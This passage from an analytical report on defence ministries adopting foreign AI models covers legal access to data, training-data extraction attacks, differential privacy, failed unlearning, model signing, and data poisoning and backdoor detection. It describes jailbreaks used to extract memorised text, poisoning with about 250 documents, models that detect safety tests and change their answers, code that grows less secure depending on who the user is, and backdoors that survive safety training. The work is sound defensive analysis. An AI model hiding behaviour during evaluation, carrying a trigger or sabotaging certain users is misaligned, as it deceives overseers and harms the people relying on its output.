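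A supplier's defences against misuse and distillation depend on logs of its customers' prompts, so strengthening them gives the supplier more knowledge of its users. Contracts usually limit what it may do with that knowledge. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a May hearing at which Microsoft testified under oath, includes the company's promise not to use the data of business and public-sector customers for advertising or commercial insight. Such a promise does not prevent the logs from being stolen or obtained by court order.

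| Form | Who can read questions and answers | What the supplier learns from logs and updates | Can American orders reach the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | The supplier and its cloud partner, unless protected hardware prevents it | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes, if either company is American |
| A foreign-owned cloud on national soil | The cloud company, with the same exception | Usage, faults and whatever its administrators can see | Yes, through an American parent company |
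| An air-gapped installation | The recipient's own staff | Only what the recipient reports | Only for data that reaches the supplier |

Moving the machines into the country shortens the route the data travels but leaves the company's administrators in place. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European cloud that is physically and operationally separate from its others and run day to day by European staff, but Amazon still owns it. A local operator reduces the foreign company's role further. Google told the deputies that it has only an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or a veto. Microsoft made a similar statement about Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini that runs Microsoft's technology on machines disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. In both cases the software still comes from the American company, so the local operator has to check each update for changes to what the software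 records or sends.

In an air-gapped installation, users' questions never leave the building. Addad and colleagues describe updates that arrive as signed packages on physical media, so information can flow in but not out. The ministry still has to tell the supplier about faults if it wants them fixed, and a report that the model misses vehicles under camouflage nets in snow is itself a secret. Staff need a way to describe such failures using invented or harmless examples.

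People also leak data by avoiding the secure system. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not describe taking secret work home, but a gap that large tempts people to paste official text into a private account, where none of the ministry's protections apply. A ministry that forbids outside tools therefore needs to offer a reasonably good one of its own.

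### What American law can reach

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which the United States passed in March 2018, requires providers of communications and remote computing services to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. According to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, the act covers foreign subsidiaries of American companies and can cover foreign companies with American customers. To get the content of communications, investigators need a warrant from an American judge, who must find reasonable grounds to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction.

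An allied general's planning documents are unlikely to be evidence of a crime, so section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) matters more to a defence ministry. It lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers abroad. Executive Order 12333 separately authorises them to collect intelligence abroad by technical means, including in bulk, without needing the provider's cooperation. Richard lists Chinese and Indian laws with a similar reach. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to support the country's intelligence services at home and abroad, so renting a Chinese service would not avoid the problem.

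On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never receive French citizens' data without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. heise online's *Not sovereign* adds that the question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for schools, town halls and local administrations. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". The data was civilian, but Microsoft would have the same duty for military data under its control.

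At the May 2026 hearing, deputies asked again whether a company must hand over data once a judge has confirmed the order and no appeal remains. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, did not answer yes or no. She said Microsoft contests such requests in court, had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Google said it obeys judges wherever it operates. Amazon said no request, including secret ones, had led it to give the American government the data of a business or government outside the United States.

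These records suggest that compelled disclosure is rare, at least for public bodies, but outsiders cannot fully check them. Google's representative explained that American law allows the company to report its FISA requests only in broad bands, such as 0 to 500. The number of past requests is also a poor guide to what an American agency would seek during a serious dispute with an ally.

### What customer-held keys change

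Microsoft argued more convincingly at the hearing that it cannot supply readable data when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can also withdraw access at any time, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Anyone who then obtains stored documents, backups, saved conversations or fine-tuning data without the key, including an American court, cannot read them.

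The model still needs readable text to answer a question. A company that controls the software could copy that text, by choice or under an order, unless the software runs in a trusted execution environment that the customer has checked. Withdrawing the encryption key later stops further reading but does not delete copies already made. The company still sees which accounts connect, when, and how much data they send.

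ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, makes the more practical objection that encryption is insufficient protection against foreign laws, partly because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too. Richard concludes that only a provider outside the reach of foreign law offers a serious guarantee. ANSSI certifies such providers under the SecNumCloud label, which adds 25 to 40 per cent to the price of the same provider's ordinary service. The French armed forces ministry runs its own internal cloud.

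Richard is right that a provider with no American parent or business can refuse American legal orders. But foreign spies, who need no court order, can still target that provider, and it may defend itself less well than a large American company would. So a ministry that leaves an American cloud for legal reasons should compare the two providers' security as well as their nationality.

### What a trained model can reveal

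Fine-tuning a model on secret data stores part of that data in the weights, and anyone who later uses or copies the model may be able to extract some of it. Neither customer-held keys nor an air gap can close this leak. Addad and colleagues describe three kinds of attack that each recover different information.

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so the attacker feeds in the record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained without it. Suppose a state has the text of one of its own encrypted cables and finds that an adversary's language model was trained on it. The state then knows that the adversary has read the cable and has probably broken the cipher.

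To carry out model inversion on an image classifier, an attacker can start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the model assigns the highest possible confidence to a label such as "friendly tank". The resulting image may show roughly how that tank looks to a thermal camera, which is what an enemy needs to build a seeker for it. Attackers can extract text from language models in a similar way. At a competition held by CISPA, a German information security research centre, teams received a trained model and a few clues, and tried to reconstruct the simulated personal profiles that the model had memorised.

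In another CISPA challenge, on property inference, teams had to work out whether a medical model's training data contained more men than women, using only the model's answers. They trained imitation models on balanced and unbalanced data and compared the answers. An enemy could use the same method on a captured target-recognition model to learn whether its training images were taken mostly in snow or desert, and so where the army that built it expects to fight.

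### The French test

In 2023 the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the French defence procurement agency, ran a public contest in such attacks for its Conference on Artificial Intelligence for Defence (CAID). Contestants attacked an "export" model that recognised aircraft in photographs. A team from Thales won both parts, and *AI Friendly Hacker* (Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues, 2024) describes how.

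In the first part, contestants received 1,600 aircraft photographs and had to find the 800 used to train the model. The model recognised 96 per cent of its training images correctly but only 84 per cent of the others, so a contestant who labelled every correctly recognised photograph "training" and the rest "test" would be right 56 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. Ten of the 39 entries did worse than this crude method.

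The Thales team trained many "shadow models", which imitated the target model but had training images the team knew. Its first attack scored 66 per cent on the imitations but only 56 per cent on the real model, because the imitations were too similar to one another. The team then varied how it trained them. For each photograph, it estimated how confident models were when they had trained on it and when they had not, and checked which pattern the real model fitted better. This method reached 61 per cent. A second method, which used the weights to measure how strongly each photograph had influenced the model, reached 64 per cent. The two methods together reached 65 per cent.

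In the second part, contestants had to name sensitive types of aircraft that the DGA's "sovereign" model had learned. The organisers had made the export model by applying a technique meant to remove that knowledge and then training the model further without the sensitive types. The Thales team got 70 per cent right by studying how the export model represented each type internally. It then taught the model the missing types and measured how fast it learned them. The model learned the types it had known before more quickly, and with this added test the team identified all of them correctly.

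Thales has overstated what these figures show. Addad and colleagues claim in their position paper that they reconstructed confidential training data. The team only sorted photographs it already had, with 65 per cent accuracy where guessing would give 50, and named aircraft types from a known list. It did not rebuild any images. Naming the aircraft types is the more serious result for a military, because a buyer could use the same test to confirm that a foreign air force had trained its model on a suspected new aircraft. The buyer would need photographs of that aircraft first, so the method is unlikely to reveal a type that outsiders have not seen.

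### How much do language models memorise?

Large language models can repeat whole passages of their training text. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the start of passages from their training data and checked whether they continued them word for word. A model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. The share rose with the size of the model, the length of the opening and how often a passage appeared in the data.

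Training a model to behave well does not remove what it has memorised. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce nearly 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 per cent.

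A famous novel is close to a worst case for memorisation, since copies and quotations are all over the internet, whereas a secret report may exist in only one copy. But fine-tuning often runs through a small collection several times, and military reports repeat names and phrases from one another. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that models of this family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, seven billion parameters could hold about three gigabytes, or more than 100,000 reports of ten kilobytes each. Earlier training will have used some of this capacity, so three gigabytes is an upper limit, but a ministry still can't assume its archive is too big to memorise.

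### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P stands for probability. S could be all the models that answer a certain question with a certain agent's name. The formula requires that such a model be almost as likely to result without the record as with it. ε (epsilon) sets how large the difference may be, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

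If δ is negligible, adding one record to the training data at ε = 1 can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an enemy analyst thinks there is an even chance that a particular message was in the training data. Studying the model can then raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,980 and the estimate could in principle rise to 99.97 per cent. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak, although known attacks usually fall far short of the limit.

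This guarantee usually comes from changing how the model is trained. The computer works out how each example would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total before applying it. No single example can then leave a clear trace, but the noise also hides some of what the model should learn.

De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) measured how much accuracy the privacy method loses on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Trained from scratch, their models classified about 81 per cent correctly at ε = 8 and about 57 per cent at ε = 1, compared with more than 95 per cent for ordinary training. The loss was much smaller when they began with a model trained on a large separate collection and applied the privacy method only to the fine-tuning. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, they reached 86.7 per cent at ε =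 8 this way, about four points below the best result without privacy. This approach suits a military, which can take a model trained on public data and apply the privacy method only when it trains on its own data.

Training a language model entirely under this limit reduces its performance more. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with ε = 2 and released in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

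The guarantee also protects only one record at a time or, for VaultGemma, one stretch of about a thousand word fragments. Military secrets are often spread over many records. If ten intercepted messages all name the same agent, training at ε = 1 protects the ten together only at ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. A new aircraft that appears in a thousand training images gets practically no protection. A model trained with differential privacy can also still reveal general facts about its data, such as that most of its training images show snow. Addad and colleagues recommend the technique only after a ministry has cleaned its data. They also advise removing highly sensitive records altogether, such as outliers, which would include the only photograph of a prototype.

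### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Thales' announcement of its victory, *French MoD challenge*, gives a military reason. A drone has to recognise its own side's aircraft as friendly, but the enemy may capture the drone, so the announcement suggests teaching it those aircraft and then erasing them. But a drone that had really forgotten them could no longer recognise them as friendly. Unlearning makes more sense for an export model, because the buyer may not need it to recognise the seller's secret aircraft.

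In the CAID contest, the Thales team found traces of the erased types by retraining. Language models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to remove knowledge while keeping the rest of the model useful. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That rose to 83 per cent after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a routine way to make a model smaller. Rounding undid much of the unlearning because the unlearning had changed the weights so little.

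A failed attack cannot prove that the data is gone, since a better attack may come later. Inspecting the weights alone cannot prove it either. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with or without a particular data record can produce the same weights. An official therefore has to rely on a log of how the model was made, and be able to trust whoever kept it.

The reliable way to keep secret data out of a released model is never to train that model on it. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate small model on each, so that deleting a record means retraining only one model. With a large language model, a ministry can leave the original weights unchanged and store everything learned from secret data in a small add-on file. Deleting the file restores the original model exactly. The ministry can also keep separate files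 for different levels of secrecy and load only those that a user is cleared for.

### Is a model trained on secret data itself secret?

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on its classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but they were not trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data centre, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearance would see it only in rare cases. The department planned to test this first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. By September the department had several companies' models on its classified networks, but Vincent mentions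 no training on secret data there.

The plan deals mainly with who sees the data during training. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, pointed out that the trained model might later reveal an agent's name to military users who are not cleared to know it. Users of one classified network do not all have the same permissions. A model trained on reports from many compartments cannot reliably trace what it learned back to the right compartment, so it cannot apply the permissions that protected the original files.

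A military can avoid much of this problem by letting the model look documents up, which leaves its weights unchanged. As The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes, such a system limits each analyst to the files the job requires. Deleting a file also removes it for good. But a sonar classifier has to learn what a submarine sounds like from recordings, so its owners must decide how secret the trained classifier is.

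General American rules point towards treating the weights as secret. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, requires people who restate classified information or generate it "in new form" to carry over the markings of the source. Weights that can reproduce a secret report fit that description fairly well, but a model that has only learned the style of military reports fits it poorly. If officials always apply the highest classification in the training data, everyone who uses the model needs that level of clearance, and an army could hardly put it in a drone that may fall into enemy hands.

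Addad and colleagues at Thales argue that the data behind an exportable model may often be exportable too. The attacks support part of this argument. If a buyer with the weights can recover some of the training data, an official who approves the model should be prepared for that data to reach the buyer. But the whole dataset would reveal far more than the model does. At CAID, skilled attackers with the full weights could sort individual photographs only a little better than chance, whereas the dataset would have given them every photograph. Officials can therefore reasonably approve the export of a model and refuse to release its training data.

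A model may also deserve a higher security classification than the data it was trained on. Addad and colleagues recommend judging the model's sensitivity separately, because training can give it abilities that no single record would provide. For example, a model trained on thousands of unclassified ship positions might learn to predict where a navy will patrol next.

The most defensible rule is to give the weights the highest label in their training data and lower it only on evidence. Good evidence would be a record showing that the most sensitive data was never used, a differential privacy guarantee with a small ε for the rest, and a failed attempt by skilled attackers to extract any training data. The label can also depend on whether people receive the weights or only the model's answers. The CAID team needed the weights for its perfect score, so an official might keep the weights secret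 and still let users with lower clearances query the model a limited number of times.

The label also matters when a ministry changes supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic's models. If those models had learned from secret data, their weights could not have gone back to the company, and the department would have had to repeat the training on each replacement. A ministry that plans to train a foreign model on its secrets should therefore settle in the contract, before the first training run, who keeps the resulting weights and who must destroy their copies.

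## How can a recipient check that a foreign model has not been tampered with?

Even after protecting its own secrets, a ministry needs to know whether the model file it holds is the one the supplier sent, and whether that file was safe to begin with. It can use cryptography to settle the first question almost completely. Nobody can yet settle the second with certainty, because a model can pass every test and still contain harmful behaviour that someone planted during training.

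### Is this the file the supplier sent?

A large model arrives as a package of files. Most hold weights, and the others hold settings, the table used to split text into tokens, and some code. The recipient checks them with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. If someone alters a single weight, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

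A fingerprint on the supplier's website protects against a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the fingerprint too. The supplier therefore adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make and anyone with the matching public key can check. For a foreign ministry the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The supplier computes the fingerprint of every file and lists them all in a manifest.
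2. It signs the manifest with its private key, which it should keep in a tamper-resistant device.
3. The ministry gets the public key by a separate route, for instance in person when the two sides sign the contract.
4. When the package arrives, the ministry checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the manifest.
5. The ministry recomputes the fingerprint of each file and compares it with the manifest. It rejects the package if a file is missing, altered or extra.
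6. It repeats the comparison when it loads the model, in case somebody has changed the copy on its own disks.

Fingerprinting Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 47 minutes at one gigabyte a second, and less if several machines shared the work.

The main standard for signing models so that recipients can detect tampering is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Nvidia has used it since 2025 to sign the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but signing is far from universal. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that model-sharing platforms enforce signing and that the industry adopt a trust standard for model files. Some companies do at least some of the checking themselves. The American delivery company DoorDash uses several families of Chinese models, and Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The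 Open-Weight AI War*, reports that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the supplier's private key signed the package. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. An attacker might also deliver an old, validly signed version of the model with known faults, so the ministry has to check that the version number is the one it expects. If the ministry fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights, the supplier's signature no longer matches, and the ministry has to sign the new version with its own key.

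Someone who uses a closed model over the internet has no file to check. Hardware attestation can show which program and weights a server has loaded, if the supplier offers it. Otherwise the user has to trust the supplier's assurance that the model has not changed.

### What is the model made from?

To catch tampering that happens before a supplier signs a file, a recipient needs a record of how the supplier produced the file. In early 2020 Russian intelligence hackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the update, which carried a genuine signature.

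The best-known standard for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google started and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. At its first level, the producer supplies a record of how it built the file. At the second, a separate build service signs the record. At the third, that service also makes the record hard to forge, even for the producer's own staff. Addad and colleagues recommend such records for defence models. They would store each model with its training context, references to its data, test reports and signatures, and require several people to approve a release.

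A buyer of ordinary software can sometimes check it by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing its cryptographic hash with that of the delivered copy. But repeating the training of a frontier model would be extremely expensive and would usually produce slightly different weights. So the buyer has to trust the training record, or an inspector who watched the training.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. For a naval logistics model, it would name the base model and its fingerprint, the datasets and their licences, the fine-tuning runs, the software libraries and the tests. The two formats in use are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, which has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX, which added sections on AI and datasets in 2024. Many software companies already use one or the other for ordinary programs.

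The list matters because a product's country of origin can be misleading. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. A ministry that bans Chinese models and buys an American product may still be running one. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research from the American network company Cisco on how country-of-origin labels can obscure a model's dependencies and inherited behaviour.

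A bill of materials depends on the supplier's honesty and on how much it knows. A recipient cannot learn from an entry such as "public web pages" what was on those pages. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an October 2026 commentary by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, took down a published list of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3 and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. American developers disclose more, but largely by choice, and an allied ministry can seldom compel them.

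### How a genuine file can be unsafe

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with the code around a model from tampering with its weights. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, which some older file formats can run when somebody opens the model. Malware scanners and formats that hold only numbers deal with most of this. Tampering with weights is harder to detect because the file contains no malicious program, only numbers that make the model behave in a certain way when given a certain input.

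Data poisoning means putting manipulated examples into a model's training data, either to make the model worse or to give it a backdoor. A model with a backdoor might, for example, write software with a security hole only when the request mentions a particular shipyard. The supplier could plant a backdoor, perhaps on its government's orders. So could an employee, or an outsider who puts text on websites where the supplier later collects training data.

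Poisoning a model's training data from outside turned out to be easier than researchers had assumed. They had thought an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

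One hundred documents were too few to create a working backdoor. With 250, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

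The team chose a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, because it is easy to measure, but users would also notice it easily. The experiment did not test whether 250 web pages could teach a model something subtle, such as playing down one country's troop movements. In smaller experiments, the team got a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned others to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The absolute number of poisoned examples mattered most in these experiments too. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language backdoor. Nobody has shown publicly that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for models with trillions of parameters.

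A recipient therefore needs more than an honest supplier, because a well-meaning developer may have unknowingly collected a few hundred hostile pages in its training data.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a ministry gives a model 10,000 tests, drawn at random from the kind of questions its staff ask, and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 0.0003. The ministry can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.03 per cent of such questions. If its staff asked 100,000 questions a day, the model might still fail up to 30 times a day.

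This bound holds only for questions like those in the test. Suppose an attacker has chosen a four-word trigger phrase, with each word taken from a vocabulary of 10,000, so that there are 10^16 possible phrases. If each of 10,000 tests contained one random four-word phrase, the chance that any of them was the trigger would be one in a trillion. The results would almost certainly be the same with or without the backdoor, so passing the tests is no evidence that the backdoor is absent. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the attacker chooses when to use the trigger.

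Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found several Chinese models that recognised safety evaluations and changed their answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. American developers have reported similar behaviour in their own models. A ministry can reduce the problem by testing with real staff work, in the format and on the network its officers will use.

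### Searching the weights for a backdoor

A recipient that has the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The largest public effort was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and is fast but works poorly on large models. The other works backwards from the model to find a trigger that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

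The programme's results show that a detector can score well on one set of models and badly on another. In one round on language models, the best four detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. Researchers then tried them on twelve models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors had hardly affected detection. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an enemy who gets many chances to use it.

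TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. A detector's alarm may therefore come from an accidental shortcut rather than tampering. Reese and colleagues report that removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. They call large language models a security crisis because the possible triggers are so numerous and can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

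Microsoft's February 2026 scanner looks for backdoors in language models. It works because a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples used to poison it. With suitable prompting, the model repeats fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings and checks whether they make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give one fixed response. It does not need the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, in which its researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

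*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a strong result for a method that assumes nothing about the trigger. But by the arithmetic used above for the 10,000 tests, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20 per cent. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. On a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

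A backdoor is even harder to find when its trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced unprompted, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, between two strings of numbers that were noise. An analyst who did not know what to look for might well have missed it.

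Other methods monitor a model as it runs to detect when a backdoor takes effect. In laboratory models with planted backdoors, simple classifiers reading the model's internal signals distinguished normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly, even when they had not been trained on the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper from the French computing research institute Inria, reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones nearly perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters. The researchers knew the triggers, and the backdoor was a harmless one that switched English text into French or German. Suppressing some of these features stopped the behaviour, but the features that best recognised the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour. A ministry that runs a model itself could use a monitor like this as an alarm,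 but has no assurance that it would detect a backdoor in another kind of model, or one whose author had expected the monitor.

### What testers have found in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's office for testing AI models, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, so a foreign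 ministry may want to repeat the tests itself, which it can do with open weights.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1 on programming tasks. The model wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of cases when the request contained nothing political, and in about 27 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused almost half of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had, as a side effect, taught it to associate certain words with something bad.

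Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works mainly for the American government, ran a larger comparison in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, producing about 460,000 lines of code. One task in the firm's technical appendix was to build an administrators' console for managing user accounts and viewing audit logs. Three of the four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt described the user as working for the American government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder added about 130 per cent more flaws than it did for a neutral user.

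| Model | Security of code for a US government user | Refusals on subjects sensitive in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130 per cent more flaws than for a neutral user | 54 per cent |
| MiniMax M2.5 | A smaller increase in flaws | 80 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A smaller increase in flaws | 8 per cent |
| Kimi K2.5 | Fewest flaws overall, fewer than the American model | 32 per cent |
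| Claude Opus 4.6 | More secure than for a neutral user | 2 per cent |

Kimi K2.5 comes from China and did best, which counts against blaming nationality. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from one experiment and says they do not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. In October, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a comparison in which Qwen3-Coder's application for an American defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable, while its code for a Chinese organisation was better. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the task and on what the testers count.

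The quality of Claude's work also depended on who was asking, though it was better for the American government. Booz Allen did not include an allied ministry among the identities it tested, so a Polish or Japanese ministry cannot assume that an American model will treat its programmers the same way as an American agency's. It should test the model under its own name, and in its own language too, because Booz Allen's published findings cover only English prompts.

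Chinese testers have found faults in Chinese models too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Researchers at Peking University found a way to make the same model generate endless output. These flaws look more like the result of hasty engineering than deliberate sabotage, because Chinese institutions published them.

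### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. Their fifth finding is that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is more cautious than what John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, said when the investigation began. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported him saying that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities".

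Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect. The criticism is fair, and the House Homeland Security Committee's stronger evidence concerns other dangers. The investigators drew on a September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, but it concerns the copying of American models. The foreword describes an attacker who used a tool built on a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks, and a Zhipu model that the American standards institute NIST rated the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The foreword's examples show that criminals can use Chinese models, but they have no bearing on whether a ministry's own copy would work against the ministry.

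Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), summarising an August article in Rest of World, reports that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. The House report has a classified annex, which may contain evidence that cannot be published. The public evidence establishes the flaws in code, the refusals and the weak resistance to hijacking, but deliberate sabotage remains a suspicion. That suspicion has some basis, because Chinese companies must help their country's intelligence services if asked, and the poisoning research shows that a developer could plant a backdoor with little effort. A careful ministry will limit the risk of sabotage without claiming that it has happened.

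*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' twelve recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees also want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants should not pay for them. The proposed records and tests would be useful to a ministry whatever country a model comes from. China requires approval for public AI services, and no American frontier model has it.

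### Can open weights be inspected?

Defenders of open-weight models reply that users can at least inspect them, which is useful. A ministry can fingerprint the file, run it on a machine with no outside connection, scan it, and repeat other people's tests on exactly the same version. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in the Rest of World article that users can also train out the censorship.

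However, engineers cannot read two trillion weights the way they read a program's source code and see what the model will do. Anthropic's 2024 experiments showed that ordinary safety training can leave a planted backdoor in place, so a model whose censorship has been removed may still contain one.

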